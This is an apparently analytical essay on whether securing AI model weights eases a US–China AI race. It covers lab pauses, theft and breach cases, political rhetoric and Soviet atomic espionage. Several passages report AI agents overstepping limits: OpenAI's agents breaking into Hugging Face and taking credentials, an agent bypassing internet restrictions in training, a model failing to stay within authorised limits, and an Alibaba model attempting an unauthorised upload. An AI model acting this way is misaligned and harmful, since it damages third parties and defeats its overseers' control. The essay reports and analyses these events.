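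The story gives a concrete example of how theft can discourage caution. The officials do not want to be reckless, but the stolen model makes a pause seem too risky. In August 2026, Zvi judged in *AI #181* that the scenario's predictions for that year had mostly come true. That is little evidence about the theft, which the authors chose to include and set in 2027. The second ending also suggests that a government can defend a lead by pooling chips after a theft.

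### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

The timing argument assumes that early security would work, which several people in these discussions doubt. The participant who disputed the timing argument thought that protecting weights from states would be unprecedented, because attackers have a large advantage whenever a system needs internet access or thousands of people need to use it. Both are likely for a model that serves customers. Another participant noted that states regularly steal classified information, so even the controls that governments use for their own secrets may not be enough.

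RAND says SL5 has to stop operations roughly equal to 1,000 leading experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. One advocate of SL5 defined success as an 80% to 90% chance that such an attack fails for two years. A commenter who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could achieve this for a file in regular use, and that RAND's list leaves out some standard spying techniques. He did not expect companies to adopt even the listed measures. In his experience, customers who asked for high assurance refused the steps it required, then installed something much weaker and called it equivalent. He thought full isolation would practically shut a lab down and give the lead to a less careful one.

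Even under the advocate's target, a leader that needs 16 months to finish would have a 7% to 14% chance of losing the weights before then, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the two years.

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that trying to keep sophisticated states out is sometimes worth the effort, and that model weights in particular are a good thing to protect. He jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think these states will always get in, or that keeping them out would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds their view reasonable, since attackers need to succeed only once and states can spend heavily on an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

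Both sides may be asking too much of security, which can help a leader without keeping thieves out forever. If it delayed the theft of X's first AI by six months, Y's earliest finish would move from month 10 to month 16, the latest date in X's own range. But X would have a better model by month 4, and Y would want to steal that one instead, so security that only delays theft would have to do so again for each new model.

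A lab also cannot install this kind of protection quickly. Reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, according to a summary of Ladish's 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. A lab that waits until it notices the danger could still disconnect its strongest model from the internet and limit its use to a few people. That would be crude and expensive, but much easier for a model used only for internal research than for one with millions of customers.

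### How leaders have used their leads

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, the leader can use its lead only for safety. With an enmity of 0.5, a theft that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.2 and double the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. A real leader can also use the time to build a more capable system, and the case for protecting its lead is weaker if it does.

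Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This supports the view that a company needs a lead before it will take an expensive precaution. But the policy only describes what the company might do, and outsiders can't check when a lead becomes significant. With four American developers so close together, Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead.

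Labs can also relax their precautions to stay on schedule. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* complained that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirements about a week before announcing, in May 2025, that it had met them. The change was the insider exception that AI Lab Watch also criticised. Anthropic called it minor, but Greenblatt was unsure because outsiders do not know how many employees the exception covers.

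The clearest example of a leader using its lead to be cautious is Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, which gave defenders about five months before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed similar hacking abilities. But Anthropic slowed only the release and kept developing stronger models in the meantime. Restricting access helps against misuse by customers but does nothing about the danger that a lab loses control of a model it is still training.

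Companies did slow development later in 2026, though not because they were comfortably ahead. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

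OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, the company stopped most work in which its strongest models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

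OpenAI was not far ahead when it did this. In September it led Anthropic on Epoch AI's index by about two months of progress, well within the margin of error. So a company does not need a long lead to pause for a few weeks after a frightening incident. The pauses probably set OpenAI back somewhat, but nobody can separate their effect from that of everything else that happened in those months.

Pauses of a few weeks are also short compared with what a serious safety problem might require. In August, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk category, but Zvi noted at the time that the model was still on track for wide release, though OpenAI reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group.

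There is less agreement about longer pauses. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%, and perhaps speed it up, because its staff and chips would move to its rivals. This argument applies to leaving the race for good. A leader that spends three months of a four-month lead on safety keeps its staff and stays ahead, and its rivals gain only time. The argument also applies if the pause outlasts the lead, because investors and employees may then start to leave.

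A leader may also be unwilling to use its lead to slow down if it cannot see what its rival is doing. In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes a model of two firms whose work raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. He reports that both firms eventually stop if they can monitor each other precisely enough. Each would still prefer to stop second, and the second firm stops only after confirming that the first has. The firm that stops first takes a risk, which a longer lead should reduce. Theft would remove that protection, although the thief might also learn how far the leader had got.

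No AI developer has had a lead comparable to the four years when only the United States had atomic weapons, so there is no direct evidence of what a developer would do with one. Developers' current leads are mostly over other American companies, and Anthropic's condition for pausing is about its competitors in general. Stopping Chinese spies would lengthen Anthropic's lead over Moonshot or Alibaba by some months, but it would not change how close Google, OpenAI and Meta are.

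## Thefts and breaches at AI companies and their use in race rhetoric

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a thief has copied a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no known case as of December 2025, and the thefts that became public in 2026 do not seem to have involved a frontier developer's weights either. Thieves have taken hardware designs, internal discussions, customers' data and the weights of less capable models.

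The public record probably misses some thefts, because neither the thief nor the victim gains from announcing one. OpenAI kept quiet for more than a year about an intrusion in early 2023. A Google engineer began copying secret files in May 2022, and prosecutors did not charge him until 2024. With delays that long, a theft in late 2025 could still be secret.

| Victim and date | What the thief got | Type | Who did it | Status |
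|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips, networks and supercomputers | Mainly hardware designs | Linwei Ding, an employee | Proven in court, under appeal |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | Algorithmic secrets | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Reported by the press in 2024 |
| Meta, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | Models below the frontier | Weights | People with legitimate access, apparently | Weights spread publicly |
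| xAI, 2025 | Confidential material about its Grok models | Algorithmic secrets | A former engineer, xAI claims | Alleged in lawsuits |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Other data | OpenAI's AI agents | Confirmed |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Billing data, credentials, datasets, some model weights | Weights and other data | Criminals | Confirmed |

### Google's supercomputer designs

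Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to his personal cloud account, and in December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, its network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

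A few months after Ding started copying Google's files, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and circulated a document claiming that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he hid both connections from Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used his identity card to make him seem to be at the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

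The files contained no model weights, and it is unclear how much they helped anyone in China. A Chinese company would have found it hard to get Google's chips manufactured, because export controls also cover the equipment for making advanced chips. The methods for coordinating thousands of chips would probably have been more useful, since a company can apply them to chips it already has.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit when he copied the files, between May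 2022 and April 2023. In late 2023, after the copying, Ding applied to a Shanghai government talent programme and promised to help China build competitive computing power.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for such a systematic theft. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. So far, the courts have found that Ding stole from Google but not that he did it for Beijing.

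### Messages, lawsuits and leaked weights

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's AI designs from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

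Internal messages are still a weak point. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. He added that OpenAI also does much of its work on Slack. The testers meant no harm, but a spy with the same access could have read a great deal about how Anthropic trains its models.

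AI companies also accuse one another of theft. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential material about Grok when he was about to join OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain such secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such complaints are only allegations, and a company has commercial reasons to make trouble for a rival. But theft can also move secrets between American developers, which matters because most of the developers closest to the frontier are American.

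Model weights have also leaked, though not those of a frontier model. Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week anyone could download it from a file-sharing network. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. In both cases, the people involved had apparently received the weights legitimately, so no break-in was needed.

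The most recent theft of weights was from Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In the first of two breaches, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026, a criminal group took billing information and login credentials, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, adds that the attackers reached some customers' datasets and partially built models. In the second breach, on 24 October, attackers entered Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Seyfferth (2026), *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, lists model weights among the data affected.

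Fireworks mostly hosts open-weight models, so the thieves could have downloaded many of the originals for free, but not the versions that customers had adapted with their own data. Stealing those versions hurts the customers but does not bring anyone closer to the frontier.

Criminals seem to prefer stealing access to models over stealing the models themselves. Greig describes "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's account with an AI provider and resell access to it. Investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and up to $1 million at some victims. The preference makes sense because a stolen account comes with the use of the provider's chips, which a thief would otherwise need to find to run a stolen model. Such resellers might also supply companies that want to distil a model, though Greig does not report that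 they do.

Some breaches are not attempts to catch up with the victim. OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

### Spies that nobody has identified

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. He later told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for this beyond his experience working there. The claim is hard to check because spies could be present without either company having noticed.

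The claim's plausibility depends on how likely any one employee is to be a spy. If two companies each have 5,000 employees, and each employee independently has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of working for Chinese intelligence, there is a 90% probability that both companies have at least one spy. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability is only about 15%. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say which figure is closer, and perhaps nobody inside them can either.

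Coxon also warned that spies could steal a model at any time, but the presence of spies does not imply this. An informant in the sales department cannot copy the weights, and few employees should be able to. Coxon suggested mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners, like those at defence contractors. Checks would cost relatively little, but hiring limits could drive good researchers to rivals.

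The Canadian company Cohere also raised an alarm in October, when it reported that a small Alibaba model had tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing during a security exercise. The restricted test environment blocked the upload, and the model attempted it in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. Concern faded within days. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the behavior was probably left over from training, and the technology site TechCrunch noted that Cohere sells models to governments and could gain if they grew wary of Chinese ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026).

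### What American politicians do with the threat

On 30 September 2026, the day after President Trump signed the voluntary safety accord with six technology companies, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access the companies' model weights, and for details of the companies' defences.

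Khanna gave two reasons, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report by Alper. China could erase the American lead with one click if it stole an advanced model's weights, and a hostile group that stole them could endanger all of humanity. The first reason assumes that the United States must win an AI race, but the second would be just as strong if there were no race.

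Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately commented. As a member of the minority party, Khanna cannot force the companies to answer. Full answers would show how often attackers try to steal weights and how close they get. Outsiders know only about the few cases that became public, which are unlikely to be typical.

Republicans have concentrated on Chinese models and distillation. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China began a joint inquiry into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their report of 20 November compares these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", referring to the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies had allegedly collected through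 fraudulent accounts.

"Stolen" is a loose word for this. The distillers broke the sellers' terms and lied about who they were, but they got only the models' answers, and the companies still had their models. Readers could easily take "stolen intelligence" to mean that spies had copied the weights. The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction, a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. In the same finding, they blamed American firms for helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

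The report recommends sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising companies that extract data illicitly. Its first recommendation, however, headed "Build the American Alternative", is to develop competitive American open-weight models. These would help American businesses avoid Chinese software, but they would also give rivals better models to download, which would undercut weight security.

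The inquiry named the food delivery company DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of them immediately responded to Smalley's questions for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from federal systems.

### Sanctions over the Ding case

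On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

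The legal basis for the sanctions was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023. It requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government does not have to prove that a foreign state was involved, so it could impose sanctions despite the loss of the espionage counts. It had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian dealer in hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

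The sanctions on MiraclePlus may matter more than those on Zhisuan, because they give investors a reason to check where a founder's technology came from. It is less clear whether the government could use the same law against distillation. A company would have to argue that answers it sells to customers contain its trade secrets, which is harder than showing that an employee copied confidential files.

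### Beijing's replies

China's government denies that theft explains the progress of its AI companies. After the US sanctioned five Chinese firms tied to a former Google engineer, the Ministry of Commerce credited that progress to long-term research, steady investment and independent innovation, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry called on Washington to reverse the sanctions and threatened unspecified "necessary measures" if it did not, according to *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

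It had reacted similarly in September, after three American agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of systematic distillation. By 18 September, ten days later, it was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale. In August, Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had dismissed the House inquiry as politically driven and a sign that America feared losing its technological dominance.

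"Necessary measures" is a stock phrase, which the ministry also used in July when the Pentagon put some Chinese research institutions on a sanctions list, according to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026). But Beijing does sometimes follow through. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China announced export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

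The two governments kept talking despite the quarrel over distillation. They agreed on the hotline for AI incidents later in September, within a week of Beijing's warning. The accusations have worsened relations so far, but they have not made cooperation impossible.

### Did the thefts change what people said?

Thefts could worsen a race by convincing people that a rival is closer than they thought, or by giving people who already want to go faster a new argument. Better security would ease the race a little in the first case, but in the second it would mostly remove an example that supporters of racing could cite. The timing of the main events fits the second explanation better.

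| Event | What people used it to support | Sign that the case was older |
|---|---|---|
| The press reveals the OpenAI intrusion, July 2024 | Warnings about Chinese theft | Aschenbrenner had published the same warning a month earlier |
| Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of distillation, February 2026 | Export controls on chips | Anthropic already supported them |
| American agencies accuse six Chinese companies, September 2026 | The House committees' recommendations | The committees had begun their inquiry in April |
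| A judge sentences Ding, September 2026 | Sanctions on his company and its investors | The law required such sanctions from 2023 |

OpenAI did not think that a foreign government was involved in its breach, but people still read it as a warning about China. After Ding's conviction in January, the FBI described his theft as a threat to America's "technological edge" and said that it benefited the People's Republic of China. Seven months later, the judge found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The fears about what could happen were reasonable, but these cases provided little evidence for them.

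The table can't rule out some influence in the other direction. Anthropic's accusations may have contributed to the House inquiry, which began two months later, although the committees cited the pattern they had seen with Huawei. A better test would count how often officials described AI as a race with China in the weeks before and after each event, but the results would be hard to interpret because Chinese companies released strong models in the same months. In July, Axios announced that China had "erased" America's lead, based on Kimi K3's test results. Neither that story nor Trump's line that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on a theft.

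NDTV drew a different conclusion from Coxon's claim. It argued that if the labs do have spies, developing AI faster without better security only gives China more to steal sooner. Khanna's letters also use the race to argue for stronger protection. People can therefore cite the threat of theft to argue for either more speed or more security, and their choice seems to depend mainly on what they already wanted.

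Breaches by the companies' own AI agents had a more visible effect than thefts, and they slowed companies down. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed such breaches. According to Alper, such incidents also strengthened calls for regulation from both parties, while Trump played them down and stressed the need to stay ahead of China. No company is on record as deciding to speed up after a theft, though a company that did so would have little reason to announce it.

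Better security for model weights would probably do little to reduce talk of a race, at least for now. Most of the accusations in 2026 were about distillation, which such security does not prevent, and much of the remaining alarm is about thefts that may not have happened. A confirmed theft of a frontier model by China could have a much larger effect. The closest precedent is the physicist Klaus Fuchs's confession in January 1950 that he had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, which came within days of President Truman's decision to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

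## Soviet atomic espionage and the early nuclear arms race

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain, spied for the Soviet Union from 1941 until early 1949. He joined Britain's early research on an atomic bomb and in 1944 moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the American-led Manhattan Project designed the first bombs. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of one of the American designs. The theft is unusually well documented, but historians still disagree about how much it mattered.

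### What the spies passed on

Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, offered his help to Soviet intelligence in 1944, when he was 19. David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only about 70 years later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). Spies across the Manhattan Project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the episode's possible lessons for AI. They made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff, which peaked at nearly 130,000, so there were probably no more than about 130 spies.

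The design of the plutonium bomb was the most valuable thing Soviet spies took. An atomic bomb explodes when enough uranium-235 or plutonium comes together to sustain a chain reaction, an amount called the critical mass. The simplest design, which the United States used on Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. Reactor-made plutonium doesn't work in this design because it gives off stray neutrons that start the reaction too early, so the bomb fizzles. Los Alamos therefore developed implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the plutonium's density cuts its critical mass to a quarter.

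Fuchs told the Soviets about the stray neutrons, which they could not have measured because they had no plutonium. He also described the implosion bomb in detail. Hall described it separately, and both men reported on ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the Manhattan Project's security staff listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job and disliked each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was also anxious to hide its cost from Congress. American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. They suspected Hall too, but the government could not use the cables in court without revealing that it had read them, and he went free.

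### How Soviet scientists used the material

The first important theft had no effect for about a year. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was possible. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. The Stanford historian David Holloway estimates in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that the project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945.

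Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made building an atomic bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. He had known about the American project for years from his spies, but he began to race only when he saw that the bomb worked and what it did to a city. Protecting the design could not have kept him from learning this.

Kurchatov wrote that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). He could not tell most of his colleagues where the guidelines came from. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Yulii Khariton, who led the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

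Soviet scientists repeated the American work for themselves, even though having the bomb design from both Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall made it less likely that the FBI had planted it. They were careful because they expected severe punishment if the first Soviet test failed. Beria was so suspicious that after the explosion he drove up to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

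### How much time the theft saved

Discussions of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union usually start with Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Holloway estimated that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, and that spying therefore saved it two to three years. He did not put the figure higher mainly because Soviet physics was strong. Two Soviet physicists had calculated a critical mass of about 10 kilograms by 1941, shortly after scientists in Britain had found that a bomb would need kilograms of material rather than tonnes.

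In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved the Soviets any time, because they spent so much effort checking what they received, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* responds that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and concludes that a saving of two to three years is plausible. It also notes that Holloway's number seems to be an informed guess. Wellerstein considers the saving very hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid the work and nobody can tell how long they would have taken without the espionage.

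The production of plutonium offers some help. A country can test a bomb only when it has both a working design and the material, so the later of the two sets the date. If the material is ready in year *M* and the scientists would have finished their own design in year *D*, a stolen design saves at most

*D* − *M* years,

and nothing if their own design would have been ready first. The Soviet Union started its first plutonium production reactor in June 1948, produced the first plutonium metal in mid-1949 and tested the bomb at the end of August. The designers were therefore waiting for plutonium, and Holloway's estimate is right only if they would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to work out implosion on their own.

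Spies may also have saved the Soviet Union time in obtaining material for a bomb. In 1943 Kurchatov learned from stolen documents that a reactor could make plutonium, which spared him from depending on uranium-235. The Soviet Union had trouble separating uranium and got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. With that method alone, it could not have tested a bomb before then, which matches Holloway's date. But the American government published the plutonium method in August 1945, in an official history called the Smyth Report. Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and a list of problems to solve. Even without spies, they would have known about plutonium by the time Stalin began his crash programme.

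Two years is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the time the stolen design saved the Soviet Union, and the true saving may have been much smaller. The spies mainly removed the risk that the first design would fail.

### Uranium set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Groves had tried to buy up the world's supply, and in December he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible source of bomb material. The Soviets searched occupied Germany for uranium, and one team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov thought that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which would be perhaps half as much time as all the espionage saved.

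In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the mountains on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The mines of the Soviet Union and its satellites produced about 110 tonnes of uranium that year and almost 1,270 tonnes in 1949, of which East Germany supplied 61%. About half of the 600,000 people in the Soviet atomic programme were prospecting for or mining uranium. Roughly 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made bomb material.

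Groves' policy seems to have delayed the Soviet Union, but it could not keep uranium from the Soviets for long, because the ore was more common than he had believed. Spies also made the shortage less damaging by helping the Soviets make a plutonium bomb work. Their poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive.

### American forecasts

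Few Americans expected the test so soon. *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, collects forecasts from the late 1940s. The table adds the CIA's forecast and Kurchatov's first schedule, which Holloway describes.

| Who | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| Kurchatov | 1947 |
| US Air Force | About 1949 |
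| Many scientists | 1952, though some thought 1970 |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Specialists on the Soviet Union, 1948 | 1953 to 1958 |
| An engineer writing in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid to late 1950s |
| Groves | In about 20 years |
| **Actual test** | **29 August 1949** |

According to War on the Rocks, Groves knew how much industry a bomb required and thought the Soviet Union could not provide it, and President Truman expected that the Soviets would never match the American achievement. The CIA repeated its forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test.

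The forecasters had little evidence. They knew that the Soviet leadership was unhappy with the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a report, from somebody who had returned from the area, of a rumoured nuclear plant behind a thirty-foot electric fence. In July 1949, American analysts had firm evidence that the Soviets were making heavy water. They calculated that heavy-water reactors could not produce enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor instead.

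William Burr adds in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts were so absorbed in the Soviet Union's broader intentions that they neglected its nuclear work. Missing the espionage was therefore only part of the mistake. Even an analyst who knew exactly what Fuchs had passed on would still have needed to know when the plutonium would be ready.

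### The four years of monopoly

For four years only the United States had atomic bombs. Declassified American government figures show that it did not have many at first.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | Baruch Plan; McMahon Act |
| 1947 | 13 | Britain decides to build a bomb |
| 1948 | 50 | Soviet blockade of West Berlin begins |
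| 1949 | 170 | First Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | Truman's hydrogen bomb decision; Korean War begins |
| 1952 | 841 | First British test; first American test of a full hydrogen bomb |
| 1953 | 1,169 | Soviet Union tests its first thermonuclear design |

The United States built up its arsenal quickly during its nuclear monopoly rather than slowing down. Its stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, a larger proportional increase than in any later two-year period, and most of that growth came before Washington learned of the Soviet test. The military wanted the bombs to offset the much larger Soviet army, so it had a reason to build them even without a nuclear rival.

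The monopoly also gave the United States less power over the Soviet Union than either side might have expected. Holloway thinks Stalin made a point of not being intimidated and did not expect a war soon. He cites a Russian study from the 1980s or 1990s that concluded that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. If that is right, the few dozen it had in 1948 were far from decisive. A leader can be years ahead in a powerful technology and still not have enough of it to dominate anyone.

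In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls were agreed, and it refused to give up its veto. The talks had failed by the end of the year, although the UN commission continued to meet.

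Early in 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada, had spied for the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe suggesting that this made international control of atomic weapons less likely. But there were larger obstacles. Between Hiroshima and the opening of the talks, the American and Soviet governments discussed how to organise negotiations but never what the bomb meant for relations between them. The physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. Holloway once agreed with Bohr that this might have led to cooperation, but he now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case.

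If Holloway's estimate is right, the spies shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950 partly because he now had a bomb, but also because the Communists had won the civil war in China and most American troops had left Korea. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* infers that without espionage the Korean War might have started later or not at all, which is possible, though the bomb was only one of Stalin's reasons for agreeing.

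### The hydrogen bomb

The White House announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Moscow had not known that the Americans could detect it, according to History News Network. The announcement started an argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, producing a much larger explosion. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war without giving it priority. In October a committee of leading scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme, partly on moral grounds.

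On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Fuchs had confessed to a British investigator a week earlier, but British police did not arrest him until 2 February, and there is little sign that his confession affected Truman's decision. The Soviet test and pressure from the military and Congress had already given Truman strong reasons to continue. Also on 31 January, he ordered a review of American strategy, which led to NSC 68, a document that called for a large military build-up.

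Fuchs's confession then added urgency. He had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, so officials feared that the Soviets had a head start. In late February the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, and on 10 March Truman approved a faster programme that included preparations for production.

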